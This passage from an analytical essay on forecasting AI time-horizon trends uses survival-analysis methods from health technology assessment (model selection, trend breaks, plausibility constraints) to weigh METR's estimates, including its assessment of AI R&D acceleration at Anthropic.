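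METR's staff disputed the tenfold gap. Kwa answered that METR's success curve uses the results of all tasks near a given length, so it is closer to the figure for a random task. For a system he took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80 per cent horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's model gave 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one. Moss accepted that it was wrong to say METR measures typical tasks, but doubted that its figure measures random ones either.

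Barry, the statistician who examined METR's modelling choices, agreed with Moss that the figure for a random task is the right one, but his Bayesian model put recent 80 per cent horizons at about twice METR's figures. He suspected that Moss's model treats errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had human times at that point. His note for METR (2026) suggests a smaller correction, an increase of about 20 per cent, with anything from zero to 50 per cent possible.

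This dispute affects the level of the trend more than its shape. Using random instead of typical tasks moves Moss's linear forecast of a one-month horizon at 80 per cent success from February 2029 to October 2030. It doesn't help a forecaster choose between a straight line and a quadratic.

### Simulated trials with a known answer

*Extrapolating Parametric Survival Models in Health Technology Assessment* (Gallacher, Kimani and Stallard, 2020) tested whether the best-scoring curve also extrapolates best, using simulated medical trials for which the true curve was known. The researchers started with four cancer trials that companies had submitted to NICE. They fitted an exponential, a Weibull and a generalised gamma curve to each one, which gave 12 "true" curves. They simulated 10,000 trials from each curve, ended the follow-up roughly where the real trial had ended, and fitted eight kinds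 of curve to the simulated data. They then compared the estimated average time before the patient died or the disease worsened or returned, depending on the trial, with the true average.

The table gives results for two cancer drug trials. In the pembrolizumab trial, about four in five patients had died or got worse. In the trial of pertuzumab, a breast cancer drug, only 7 per cent had died or had their cancer return. An estimate counts as accurate if it is within 10 per cent of the true value.

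| Trial and true curve | Lowest AIC was the true form | Estimate accurate | Lowest BIC was the true form | Estimate accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pembrolizumab, exponential | 71% | 77% | 96% | 84% |
| Pembrolizumab, Weibull | 34% | 60% | 26% | 66% |
| Pembrolizumab, generalised gamma | 94% | 25% | 92% | 26% |
| Pertuzumab, exponential | 65% | 67% | 94% | 93% |
| Pertuzumab, Weibull | 7% | 23% | 1% | 25% |
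| Pertuzumab, generalised gamma | 5% | 18% | 4% | 15% |

BIC did very well when the true curve was exponential, largely because its penalty favours the curve with the fewest parameters. In the pertuzumab trials where the true curve was a generalised gamma, the exponential still had the lowest BIC 86 per cent of the time. A forecaster with data on 15 AI systems should expect a similar bias towards the exponential.

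Finding the right form didn't guarantee a good estimate. In the pembrolizumab trials where the true curve was a generalised gamma, both scores nearly always identified the correct form, but only about a quarter of the estimates were accurate. In the pertuzumab trials with the same kind of true curve, the generalised gamma was accurate in 20 per cent of simulations, while an ordinary gamma curve, the wrong form, was accurate in 65 per cent. There were too few events to estimate the generalised gamma's extra parameter precisely, and the simpler curve's estimates varied much less.

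When the true curve in the pembrolizumab trials was a Weibull with a mean of 5.8 months, log-normal curves overestimated the mean by 93 per cent on average and Gompertz curves by 151 per cent. Choosing the curve with the lowest BIC gave an estimate of at least 23.7 months, about four times the true mean, in one simulated trial out of twenty. Checking that AIC and BIC agreed did not improve accuracy in the simulations with an exponential truth, where 83 per cent of estimates were accurate when both scores chose the same curve, against 84 per cent when BIC alone was used.

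When Gallacher and colleagues followed every simulated patient until the event, the curves with the best AIC and BIC gave nearly identical, unbiased estimates, but complete follow-up left nothing to extrapolate.

### Flexible curves

If the standard curves are too rigid, more flexible ones might extrapolate better. *Comparing current and emerging practice models for the extrapolation of survival data* (Kearns, Stevenson and colleagues, 2021) tested this on simulated patients from a high-risk group and a low-risk group. The combined hazard changed direction twice, after about half a year and after 21 months, and then rose as the patients aged. The simulations varied from 100 to 600 patients and from two to four years of follow-up, so the data always included both changes.

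As expected, the flexible curves fitted the data better than the standard curves, which missed both turns. The results for extrapolation were different. The table gives the average squared error in the log hazard, over the data and the extrapolation together, for the smallest and largest datasets.

| Type of curve | 100 patients, 2 years | 600 patients, 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Standard curves, chosen by AIC | 1.01 | 1.15 |
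| Spline curves (Royston–Parmar) | 1.98 | 1.40 |
| Generalised additive model | 32.89 | 1.53 |
| Fractional polynomial, one term | 312.40 | 9.14 |
| Dynamic model, fading trend, fixed level | 3.75 | 0.35 |
| Dynamic model, fading trend, drifting level | 0.51 | 0.27 |

Splines join polynomial pieces smoothly, generalised additive models add up many small curves, and fractional polynomials use powers of time. Dynamic models let the hazard's trend change during the trial. In the versions shown, the trend fades after the data end, so the hazard levels off.

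With two years of follow-up, none of the models detected the long-run rise in the hazard. More data greatly improved the generalised additive and fixed-level dynamic models, and both could then detect it. The standard curves did not improve with more data because their shapes were wrong. They often did relatively well with shorter follow-up, but only because the falling hazards they predicted happened to lie near the true rising ones. Among the standard curves, the one that fit the data best typically extrapolated worst.

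The dynamic model with a drifting level had the lowest error in all nine combinations of patient numbers and follow-up length. A similar model for time horizons would let the growth rate change within the record and hold it nearly steady afterwards. But Kearns and colleagues tested only one hazard shape, so the ranking may not hold for others.

They also used a real trial of abiraterone, a prostate cancer drug. They fitted curves to an early data cut, with a median follow-up of about 13 months, and compared the forecasts with results at a median of 36 months. The hazard was rising in the early data, and most of the curves extended the rise. In the placebo group it began to fall almost immediately after the early cut, and in the abiraterone group it fell after about two and a half years. The flexible models could follow turns that were in the data, but none of the curves predicted these later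 ones.

### Using the scores

Analysts still rely heavily on these scores. Gallacher and colleagues report that all 28 cancer appraisals at NICE in 2017 used AIC or BIC to choose a survival curve, usually along with a judgement of whether the curve was plausible. Companies' economic models in that year's appraisals covered an average of 31 years, 15 times the median follow-up.

Cao and colleagues also inspected their curves by eye, but when AIC and BIC disagreed they chose the curve with the lowest BIC, because they considered its stricter penalty better suited to long-term extrapolation. They therefore used the exponential for the nivolumab group. Gallacher and colleagues found BIC better than AIC mainly when follow-up was mature, and that both could mislead when it wasn't. In Cao and colleagues' study, the nivolumab treatment cost ¥116,374 per quality-adjusted life year, not far below the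 higher of the study's two limits, ¥134,037. They varied the costs, the quality-of-life weights and the parameters of the chosen curves, but did not test a Weibull curve.

Large differences in score are more useful. METR compared linear, hyperbolic and exponential curves for systems released from 2019 to March 2025, and reports that the exponential fitted much better than the other two. Korenblit also compared three ways of describing how much people's completion times vary on the same task. The LOO score was −1097.5 for a Student's t distribution, −1164.9 for a log-normal and −1219.3 for a Weibull. The Weibull's score is 122 points below the Student's t, which is good reason to drop it for that purpose. Moss's four trends are at most 6 points apart, so their scores can't justify discarding any of them or trusting one much more than the rest.

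## Deciding which data to fit and whether the trend has changed

AIC, BIC and cross-validation compare curves fitted to the same data, so forecasters can't use them to decide how far back the data should go. A long window gives a more precise growth rate because it contains more measurements, but it may mix periods in which progress had different causes and speeds. A short window better reflects recent progress, but the result depends on only a few systems.

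Suppose a new leading AI system appears every three months, the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of half a doubling, and the time horizon doubles every six months. An exponential fitted to six years of systems gives a doubling time with a 95 per cent interval of 5.7 to 6.3 months. If the fit uses only the last eighteen months, which contain seven systems, the interval widens to 4.4 to 9.5 months. Halving the window nearly triples the standard error of the slope, because it removes half the points and leaves the rest spread over half the time.

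Now suppose that growth sped up eighteen months ago to one doubling every three months. The six-year fit gives a doubling time of about 5.1 months, far from the current rate, but its interval is still narrow. The eighteen-month fit has an interval of 2.5 to 3.7 months, which includes the true value. The better window therefore depends on whether the trend has changed, which the forecaster doesn't know.

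### Doubling times by period

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated the doubling time over three time windows, using both the original suite of 170 tasks and the enlarged suite of 228.

| Models included | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth looks faster the later the window starts. METR noticed this in its first report, in March 2025, which mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months in 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, that estimate rested on six data points. By August 2025, Redwood Research estimated the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

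The next table extends four of these rates for two years from November 2026, when the longest horizon was about one working week (40 hours).

| Doubling time | Window | Growth in two years | Horizon in November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 13-fold | 3 working months |
| 131 days | Since 2023, enlarged suite | 48-fold | Nearly 1 working year |
| 110 days | November 2026 figure | 100-fold | 2 working years |
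| 89 days | Since 2024, enlarged suite | 300-fold | 6 working years |

All four forecasts are exponentials, and they still differ by a factor of 23.

Trends fitted to short windows are also more sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57 and 35 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. These changes shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The doubling time over the full record stayed the same, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the three earliest models. Kinniment and colleagues have since rebuilt the suite again, so the change in doubling time from 89 days to 110 isn't good evidence of a slowdown.

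The start of a window matters as much as its length. On the enlarged suite, the GPT-4 versions of March and November 2023 have almost the same horizon, 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. A window that begins in 2024 starts just after these eight months of almost no growth, so the trend looks faster than in a window that begins in 2023 and includes them.

The fast stretch may be partly due to task difficulty, which Nguyen and Fithian found to be nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. The horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), mostly within that range, and doubled about every 80 days. It then doubled about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. Two pairs of systems are too few to measure a rate, but the comparison is a reason to distrust a doubling time that relies heavily on data from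 2024.

A single new system rarely settles which window of data to fit. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts that the long-run rate, a doubling every seven months, implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that Cotra raised this to 24 in case the faster recent rate was real. Weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too low. But the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the 6.4 or so hours predicted by extending the long-run rate from Opus 4.5's five hours. The evidence against the long-run rate was a run of systems that were nearly all above its trend line.

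### Fitting a break

Instead of dropping the early data, a forecaster can keep them and let the growth rate change once. For time horizons, a trend with one break is

log₂ H = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

The horizon grows by b doublings a year before the break date τ and by b + c afterwards. This curve bends at τ but doesn't jump. Adding a term that switches on at τ creates a jump. If c is zero, the jump is a one-off gain and growth continues at its old pace.

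A forecaster without a date in mind usually fits the curve with a break at every possible date τ and keeps the date that gives the smallest error. Noise makes any record bend somewhere, even if the trend hasn't changed, and this search picks the date where the bend is largest. The Chow test, a standard test for a break, assumes that the analyst chose the date beforehand. Ten independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5 per cent. Counting τ as an extra parameter in AIC doesn't fully correct for the search either, because the theory behind AIC's penalty fails when there is no break and τ has no meaning.

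Simulation gives a fairer test of whether the trend has changed. The forecaster generates thousands of datasets from an unbroken trend with realistic noise, runs the same search for a break on each, and counts how often the fit improves as much as it did on the real data.

Even if the pace has changed, the change may have been gradual, so finding a break in the trend doesn't rule out superexponential growth. Suppose the horizon's growth rate rises smoothly from two doublings a year to four over six years. A curve that grows at 2.5 doublings a year for the first three years and 3.5 for the last three stays within 14 per cent of the smooth curve throughout, a difference too small to detect when a single measurement may be wrong by a factor of two. If the smooth curve's growth rate keeps rising at the same pace, that curve is 3.6 times as high as the broken one two years after the data end,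 and 29 times as high after four.

When Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit best across three measures. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Epoch divided the models by how developers built them, so it didn't have to search for the date when the trend changed. The division isn't clean, though, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computing power at time of use and written-out reasoning within the same few months. A fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had little power to detect one.

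### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most closely examined trend break so far is at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there from August to October 2026, studying how fast the company was improving its models, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. METR estimated the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

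Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not uncertainty about which models to fit. An index also depends on an assumed distribution of task difficulty, which affects how many points separate the strongest models. Under other assumptions, METR's ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Multiplying 15 points a year by those ratios gives a gain of 33 to 87 points over two years. METR also drew on evidence it couldn't publish when it judged the overall speed-up to be around twofold.

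The baseline is uncertain too. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations. The scores may understate Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the 1.9 too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would also exaggerate the change.

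Whether the index jumped or changed slope matters more for a forecast than the exact ratio, because only a change of slope affects the later rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models in METR's data don't fit that account, and adding the recent ones raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. But a jump combined with a change of slope is still possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different subsets of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit well. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes them to be versions of the same underlying models. If so, the chart has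 fewer independent points than it appears to.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026, but that other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast, which is consistent with the speed-up behind the 2027 forecasts of Lifland and colleagues. The evidence is mixed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

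After METR's report came out, the LessWrong contributor nostalgebraist offered a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). The contributor notes that the ordinary Epoch index had an earlier break in 2024, when its slope roughly doubled, mainly because of an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's slope also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. The contributor suggests that both breaks came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic took up later.

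The two explanations imply different curves. If Anthropic adopted a technique that others already had, its slope should stay at the new value until the technique stops producing gains or another one arrives. If AI is speeding up research, each better model should steepen the slope again. METR's account allows for some of both, with reinforcement learning perhaps starting the change and AI's help sustaining it.

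Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and the evidence for ruling out training compute. The index curve is public, so anyone can refit it and dispute the 1.9, but the 80 per cent figure depends much more on METR's judgement.

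### Keeping the observed curve and fitting the tail

Survival analysts have a version of the short window, called a piecewise model. They use the observed survival curve as it stands up to a chosen cut point and fit a parametric curve only to what happens afterwards, most simply an exponential:

average survival = area under the observed curve up to the cut point + share alive at the cut point × average remaining survival

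If the hazard is constant after the cut point, average remaining survival is the total time patients were observed after that point, divided by the number of deaths in that time. The method suits diseases in which the hazard starts high, for instance because the frailest patients die early, and then levels off. However, few patients may be left after the cut point to estimate the tail of the curve.

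A hypothetical trial follows all 100 of its patients for 30 months. Of the 100, 56 are alive at 12 months, 43 at 18, 35 at 24 and 31 at 30, with deaths spread evenly between those dates. The table gives average survival for three cut points, with a 95 per cent interval that covers only the uncertainty in the tail's hazard.

| Cut point | Deaths after it | Average survival | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
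| 12 months | 25 | 26 months | 20–34 |
| 18 months | 12 | 28 months | 21–40 |
| 24 months | 4 | 32 months | 21–61 |

The estimate rises as the cut point moves later, because the hazard was falling during the trial. The latest cut point follows that fall most closely, but its estimate is based on four deaths. With one fewer death after month 24, the estimate would be 38 months, and with one more it would be 28. An analyst who wanted a drug to look good could move the cut point and give a clinical argument for each choice.

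Even if you wait for the hazard to settle, it may change later. In the abiraterone trial that Kearns and colleagues used, the hazard changed direction after the early data cut, so no cut point within the early data would have revealed the change.

AI forecasters are more exposed to this problem than survival analysts. In the example with a cut at 24 months, almost half of the estimated average survival comes from the period the trial observed, and that part stays the same whatever the shape of the tail. A forecast of when AI will reach a given time horizon comes entirely from the tail, the extrapolated part of the curve.

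### A procedure for choosing the window

Forecasters should choose the period to fit, and write down the reason, before the newest results arrive. The reason should be something other than a bend in the time horizons, such as OpenAI's release of its first reasoning model in September 2024. Forecasters who searched the data for a break date should say so and report how often the same search finds a break in simulated data that has none.

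The forecast should also be shown for several windows side by side, so that readers can see how much the choice of window matters. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, doubling times of 196 and 89 days give a one-month horizon in December 2027 and May 2027, only about seven months apart. For a horizon of 125 years of work, the two dates are almost four years apart.

Before relying on a break in a trend, a forecaster needs an explanation for it that can be tested against other evidence. If reinforcement learning caused the break, other developers' trends should bend when they adopt the same methods. If AI's help with research caused it, the slope should keep rising at the companies with the strongest internal models and rise more slowly at others. Until there is such evidence, the forecast should include both the long-run rate and the recent rate.

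## Ruling out curves with outside knowledge

Comparing fit and choosing a data window usually leave several candidate curves. Analysts who advise health agencies then use evidence from outside the clinical trial. A plausibility constraint is a condition, based on knowledge from outside the fitted data, that an extrapolation must meet. For example, a survival curve shouldn't imply that 80-year-olds with cancer die at a lower rate than other 80-year-olds.

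The standard procedure comes from guidance written for NICE. Latimer (2011), in *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 14*, reviewed 45 NICE appraisals of cancer treatments and found that the vast majority had not chosen their survival curves systematically. Latimer proposed four steps:

1. Plot the hazard in the trial to see which curves could describe it.
2. Fit the standard curves that match the plot, or piecewise and flexible curves if none do.
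3. Compare the fits using AIC and BIC. If many patients are still alive, also judge each curve's tail against external data, biology and expert opinion.
4. Choose a main curve, then repeat the analysis with every other plausible curve.

The plot in the first step uses a property of the Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k). Taking logarithms twice gives

ln(−ln S(t)) = k ln t − k ln s

If a Weibull curve is right, a plot of the left-hand side against ln t is a straight line with slope k. A slope of 1 means a constant hazard, and a clear bend means no single Weibull curve fits the data. Latimer considers a curve suitable only if it fits the data and has a plausible tail.

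Feng, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness of nivolumab plus ipilimumab versus lenvatinib or sorafenib*, followed similar steps for a liver cancer treatment in China. They fitted twelve types of curve and dropped those with a poor fit or an implausible tail, such as one that predicted more patients alive without progression than alive in total. They kept five curves for each of four outcomes, which made 625 combinations. The treatment cost far more per quality-adjusted life year than the study's threshold in every combination, so the choice among the remaining curves didn't affect the conclusion.

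### Mortality tables and registries

Rutherford, Lambert and colleagues (2020), in *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 21*, recommend building general mortality into the model. They split the hazard into two parts:

h(t) = h*(t) + λ(t)

Here h*(t) is the death rate of people of the same age and sex in the general population, and λ(t) is the extra hazard from the disease. The analyst takes h*(t) from national statistics and fits a curve only to λ(t). Because λ(t) can't be negative, the total hazard can't fall below the population rate.

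Rutherford and colleagues tested this on simulated patients. A flexible curve without the population rate matched the three years of trial data almost perfectly, but its hazard later fell below that of the general population, so it overestimated survival. A curve with the population rate stayed close to the true hazard for 40 years. They also deliberately used the wrong mortality table, for Finnish women in 2000 instead of the English population in 2009. That curve slightly underestimated survival but did better than the one without the population rate.

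Some analysts instead cap the curve by using the population rate wherever the curve's hazard would fall below it. The table compares the two methods for a hypothetical cancer whose hazard halves each time the survival time doubles. The population rate starts at 1 per cent a year and rises by a tenth every year.

| Years since treatment | General population | Fitted curve, no limit | Curve with cap | Population rate plus curve |
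|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6% | 10% | 10% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 5% | 5% | 7.6% |
| 20 | 6.7% | 2.5% | 6.7% | 9.2% |

The cap has no effect for at least the first ten years, and by year 20 it gives the survivors the same risk as people who were never ill. Adding the two rates instead gives them some extra risk at every age.

Registries of earlier patients with the same disease give a tighter limit. In Latimer's example, a registry shows 10 per cent of patients alive after five years, so curves that predict 0 or 40 per cent are probably wrong. Registry data can also go directly into the model. *The Predicted Impact of Ipilimumab Usage on Survival* took long-term death rates from a registry of 1,158 patients with the most advanced stage of melanoma, a skin cancer, and added the death rates of the UK population aged 56.

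Registry patients may differ from trial patients, so a curve that doesn't match the registry isn't necessarily wrong. Registries also rarely cover a new drug, so they mainly constrain the curve for the comparison group, and the analyst has to assume how long the new drug's advantage lasts. Latimer asks for at least three scenarios, in which the advantage ends with the trial, fades over time or lasts for life.

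### Asking experts for ranges

When analysts have no long-term data, they ask clinicians for their judgment. According to *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*, analysts usually ask them either to pick the most plausible curve or to predict survival at a particular date, and both approaches are open to bias. An expert shown five curves will tend to choose one of them, even if all five are wrong.

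*Technical Support Document 26* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking each expert for a probability distribution instead. An expert might say that five-year survival is equally likely to be above or below 20 per cent, and has a one-in-four chance of being below 15 per cent. In *Structured expert elicitation to inform long-term survival extrapolations using alternative parametric distributions*, Ayers, Cope and colleagues (2022) asked six experts for distributions of survival at three, five and ten years, based on a trial with 13.3 months of follow-up. Oakley and colleagues found that most NICE appraisals have not used a structured method of this kind.

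They also suggest checking experts' figures against a constant hazard. If half the patients are alive after two years and the hazard never changes, 18 per cent are alive after five. A falling hazard would leave more alive, so an expert who expects one but puts five-year survival at 10 per cent has given inconsistent answers and can reconsider them.

Rutherford and colleagues warn that judging plausibility after seeing the extrapolations is inherently subjective and can reflect personal bias. They advise analysts to look for external data early and to include its use in the analysis plan.

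### Plausible curves that missed the survivors

Immunotherapies, which help the immune system attack cancer, are a hard test of this procedure because some patients survive much longer than expected from earlier experience. In the first case, ipilimumab for advanced melanoma, Bullement, Latimer and Bell Gorrod (2019), in *Survival extrapolation in cancer immunotherapy*, fitted curves to trial data with at least three years of follow-up and compared the predictions with data from two years later.

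They first rejected the exponential, Weibull and Gompertz curves, because the hazard in the trial had risen and then fallen. The trial admitted only patients expected to live at least 16 weeks, so a low hazard at the start made sense, and the later fall could reflect the survival of patients who responded to treatment. The remaining standard curves, the splines and a mixture of two Weibull curves all fitted reasonably well. These curves predicted that between 10.1 and 13.2 per cent of patients on ipilimumab would be alive after five years, but 18.1 per cent were.

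The model used in NICE's appraisal predicted 17.5 per cent survival at five years. It followed the observed survival curve for two years, used a log-normal curve fitted to the remaining patients until year five, and then switched to registry death rates. Bullement and colleagues credit outside information for the accuracy of this model and of models that assume some patients are cured. But the NICE model used registry data only from year five, so its good prediction for that year came from the trial data. It overestimated survival in the comparison group, predicting 11.0 per cent when the actual figure was 8.1 per cent.

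The registry showed that about 4.2 per cent of melanoma patients were alive after 15 years without ipilimumab. An analyst who had treated that figure as a minimum would have rejected the curves that later failed, because only the NICE model and the two cure models predicted at least that many survivors in both groups.

In the second case, the outside judgement was too pessimistic. Nivolumab's manufacturer used a log-logistic curve to extrapolate survival in a type of lung cancer. The reviewers appointed to check its submission noticed that the hazard eventually fell below that of the general population and called this "wholly implausible", as Kearns, Stevenson and colleagues (2022) recount in *Dynamic and Flexible Survival Models for Extrapolation of Relative Survival*. The company's curve gave an average survival gain of 1.31 years, or 1.16 after the company added a cap. The reviewers' own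 curve gave 0.64 years. It held the hazard constant from week 40, although they had argued that the hazard should rise as patients aged.

In NICE's *Nivolumab for previously treated squamous non-small-cell lung cancer* (2017), the committee found the company's predicted gain implausible and took the need for a cap as a sign that the log-logistic curve was unsuitable. Clinical experts had said that some patients would probably survive for a long time. The committee accepted that the risk of death might fall, but thought the size of the fall was highly uncertain. It preferred a generalised gamma curve for overall survival.

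After seeing five-year data, the company and the committee agreed that this curve had probably underestimated survival, according to NICE's *Committee discussion* of the drug's review. The committee's constant-hazard curve for survival without progression had also been consistently too low. The exact figures are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how large the errors were. The mortality limit was correct, but it did little to narrow the choice, because curves with very different survival gains all satisfied it.

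The same bias appeared with avelumab, an immunotherapy for a rare skin cancer. *Evaluation of survival extrapolation in immuno-oncology using multiple pre-planned data cuts* (Bullement, Willis and colleagues, 2020) used hazard plots to discard three standard curves, but every remaining curve fitted to the earliest data underestimated later survival. Experts made a similar mistake about a therapy that uses modified immune cells to treat childhood leukaemia. In *Integrating expert opinion with clinical trial data to extrapolate long-term survival*, survival at 24 months was 66 per cent. The most optimistic expert predicted this almost exactly, and the others' estimates were too low.

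The clinicians and reviewers in these cases knew the disease well, but mostly from older treatments, so their experience was a poor guide to a drug that worked differently.

### What a capability curve implies about inputs

Someone forecasting AI progress can apply the same procedure by calculating how much computing power, electricity, money and research each curve implies, and rejecting curves that need more than anyone could supply. The forecaster should first check that these limits don't rule out growth that has already happened.

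Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 0.45 for the horizon's response to effective compute conflicts with the recent growth METR has measured. With that value, the recent doubling time of 3.6 months would require effective compute to grow about 170-fold a year. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient, effective compute grows only 14-fold. Either the inputs have grown faster than this or the horizon now responds more strongly to them.

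Suppose inputs grow 14-fold a year and the response has risen to match, to about 0.88. Each doubling of the horizon then takes 2.2 times as much effective compute. The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and shows what three curves imply for November 2028. The first is an exponential with a doubling time of 3.6 months. The other two are superexponentials that start at the same pace, with each doubling taking 8 per cent less time than the last. The money and electricity figures are based on the assumptions that the largest training run now costs $1 billion and draws 300 megawatts, and that chips do 40 per cent more computation per dollar and per watt each year.

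| | Exponential | Superexponential, each doubling needs equal growth in effective compute | Superexponential, each doubling needs 8% less growth than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in November 2028 | 2 working years | 11 working years | 11 working years |
| Growth in effective compute | 196-fold | 1,390-fold | 196-fold |
| Growth in training compute | 16-fold | 113-fold | 16-fold |
| Cost of the largest run | $8 billion | $58 billion | $8 billion |
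| Power for the largest run | 2.4 gigawatts | 17 gigawatts | 2.4 gigawatts |

New AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues, so it will grow about sixfold in these two years. On the exponential, the largest training run's share of new capacity would have to rise to about 2.5 times what it is now, which a leading company might manage. On the middle curve, the share would have to rise to about 18 times what it is now. That run would also use 17 gigawatts, more than the 4 to 16 gigawatts that Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected in 2025 for the largest training runs in 2030.

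The forecaster can therefore reject the middle curve if algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year. But if they improved about ninefold a year, a 16-fold increase in training compute would be enough to match the curve. That rate is well within Whitfill and colleagues' interval for algorithmic progress, so existing evidence doesn't rule it out.

The last curve, which has the form Lifland prefers, needs exactly the same inputs as the exponential, so limits on inputs cannot rule out one without the other. To choose between them, a forecaster needs evidence on how much effective compute each successive doubling takes.

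### Estimates of the limits

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each of four possible bottlenecks would allow by 2030. The table gives its ranges as multiples of GPT-4's training compute, which Epoch AI estimates at about 2 × 10^25 operations.

| Bottleneck | Largest feasible run in 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Electricity, with training spread over several sites | 1,000 to 100,000 |
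| Chip production | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Training data | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays in passing data between chips | 150,000 to 5 million |

Overall, Epoch AI judged that a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030. If training compute grows fourfold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it reaches that size in late 2029. The limits would therefore matter little to a forecast for 2027 or 2028 that assumes this growth continues, and much more to a forecast for the 2030s. The limits are also imprecise, as the range for chips spans a factor of 50, or nearly three years of growth at that pace.

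Money may run short around the same time. Under the assumptions in the worked example, fourfold annual growth raises the cost of the largest run from $1 billion to about $67 billion by November 2030. OpenAI projects that its spending growth will slow before then.

Limits on inputs rule out only curves that rise too fast, so a forecaster who applies no other constraint will lean towards slow growth. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 500 hours needs no unusual inputs. Starting from 40 hours with the same underlying doubling time, it reaches about 450 hours in November 2028. If effective compute grows 196-fold by then, the horizon's average response to it is about 0.46, almost the same as Whitfill and colleagues' original estimate. In the second year alone, the response is about 0.25. A forecaster who chooses this curve should explain why the gains from effective compute would shrink so much,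 just as one who chooses a superexponential has to explain why doublings get easier.

### When a limit is really an opinion

AI has no counterpart to population mortality, because national mortality tables are based on recorded deaths in whole populations, while the limits on AI inputs are forecasts. Companies can also respond to a shortage by building power stations, buying different chips or finding algorithms that need less computing power.

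Expert judgement about AI has often been too cautious, as it was about immunotherapy. By November 2026 the longest horizon was about 40 hours, well above Cotra's forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. Some forecasts have erred in the opposite direction, such as the hyperbolic curves on LessWrong that reached an infinite horizon by November 2026. An expert's sense of what is plausible can't replace an estimate of the inputs, and widening the range only upwards would correct only for excessive caution.

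The calculation behind a constraint can also hide the modeller's prior. Using 0.45 instead of 0.88 for the response raises the growth in effective compute that the exponential requires by November 2028 from 196-fold to about 29,000-fold. A forecaster who expects progress to slow could choose 0.45 and present the exponential as physically impossible. Using the wrong mortality table did little harm in Rutherford and colleagues' simulation, but using the wrong response can change whether a curve is ruled out.

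The best defence is to state each constraint as a number with a date, so that others can check it. Ge and colleagues published a curve whose ceiling was below five hours, and results from later models refuted it within about a year. The same evidence would not have refuted an unstated feeling that AI progress must level off. In the worked example, a forecaster could state that training compute will grow no more than fourfold a year, that algorithms will improve no more than 3.5-fold a year, and that the response will stay at 0.88. The predicted horizon is then about 400 hours in November 2027 and 4,100 hours in November 2028, compared with about 530 and 22,600 hours for the superexponentials. The gap in 2027 is smaller than METR's usual error bars, so forecasters could not tell from the horizon alone which assumption had failed until the second year. They could tell sooner by measuring training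 compute and algorithmic efficiency.

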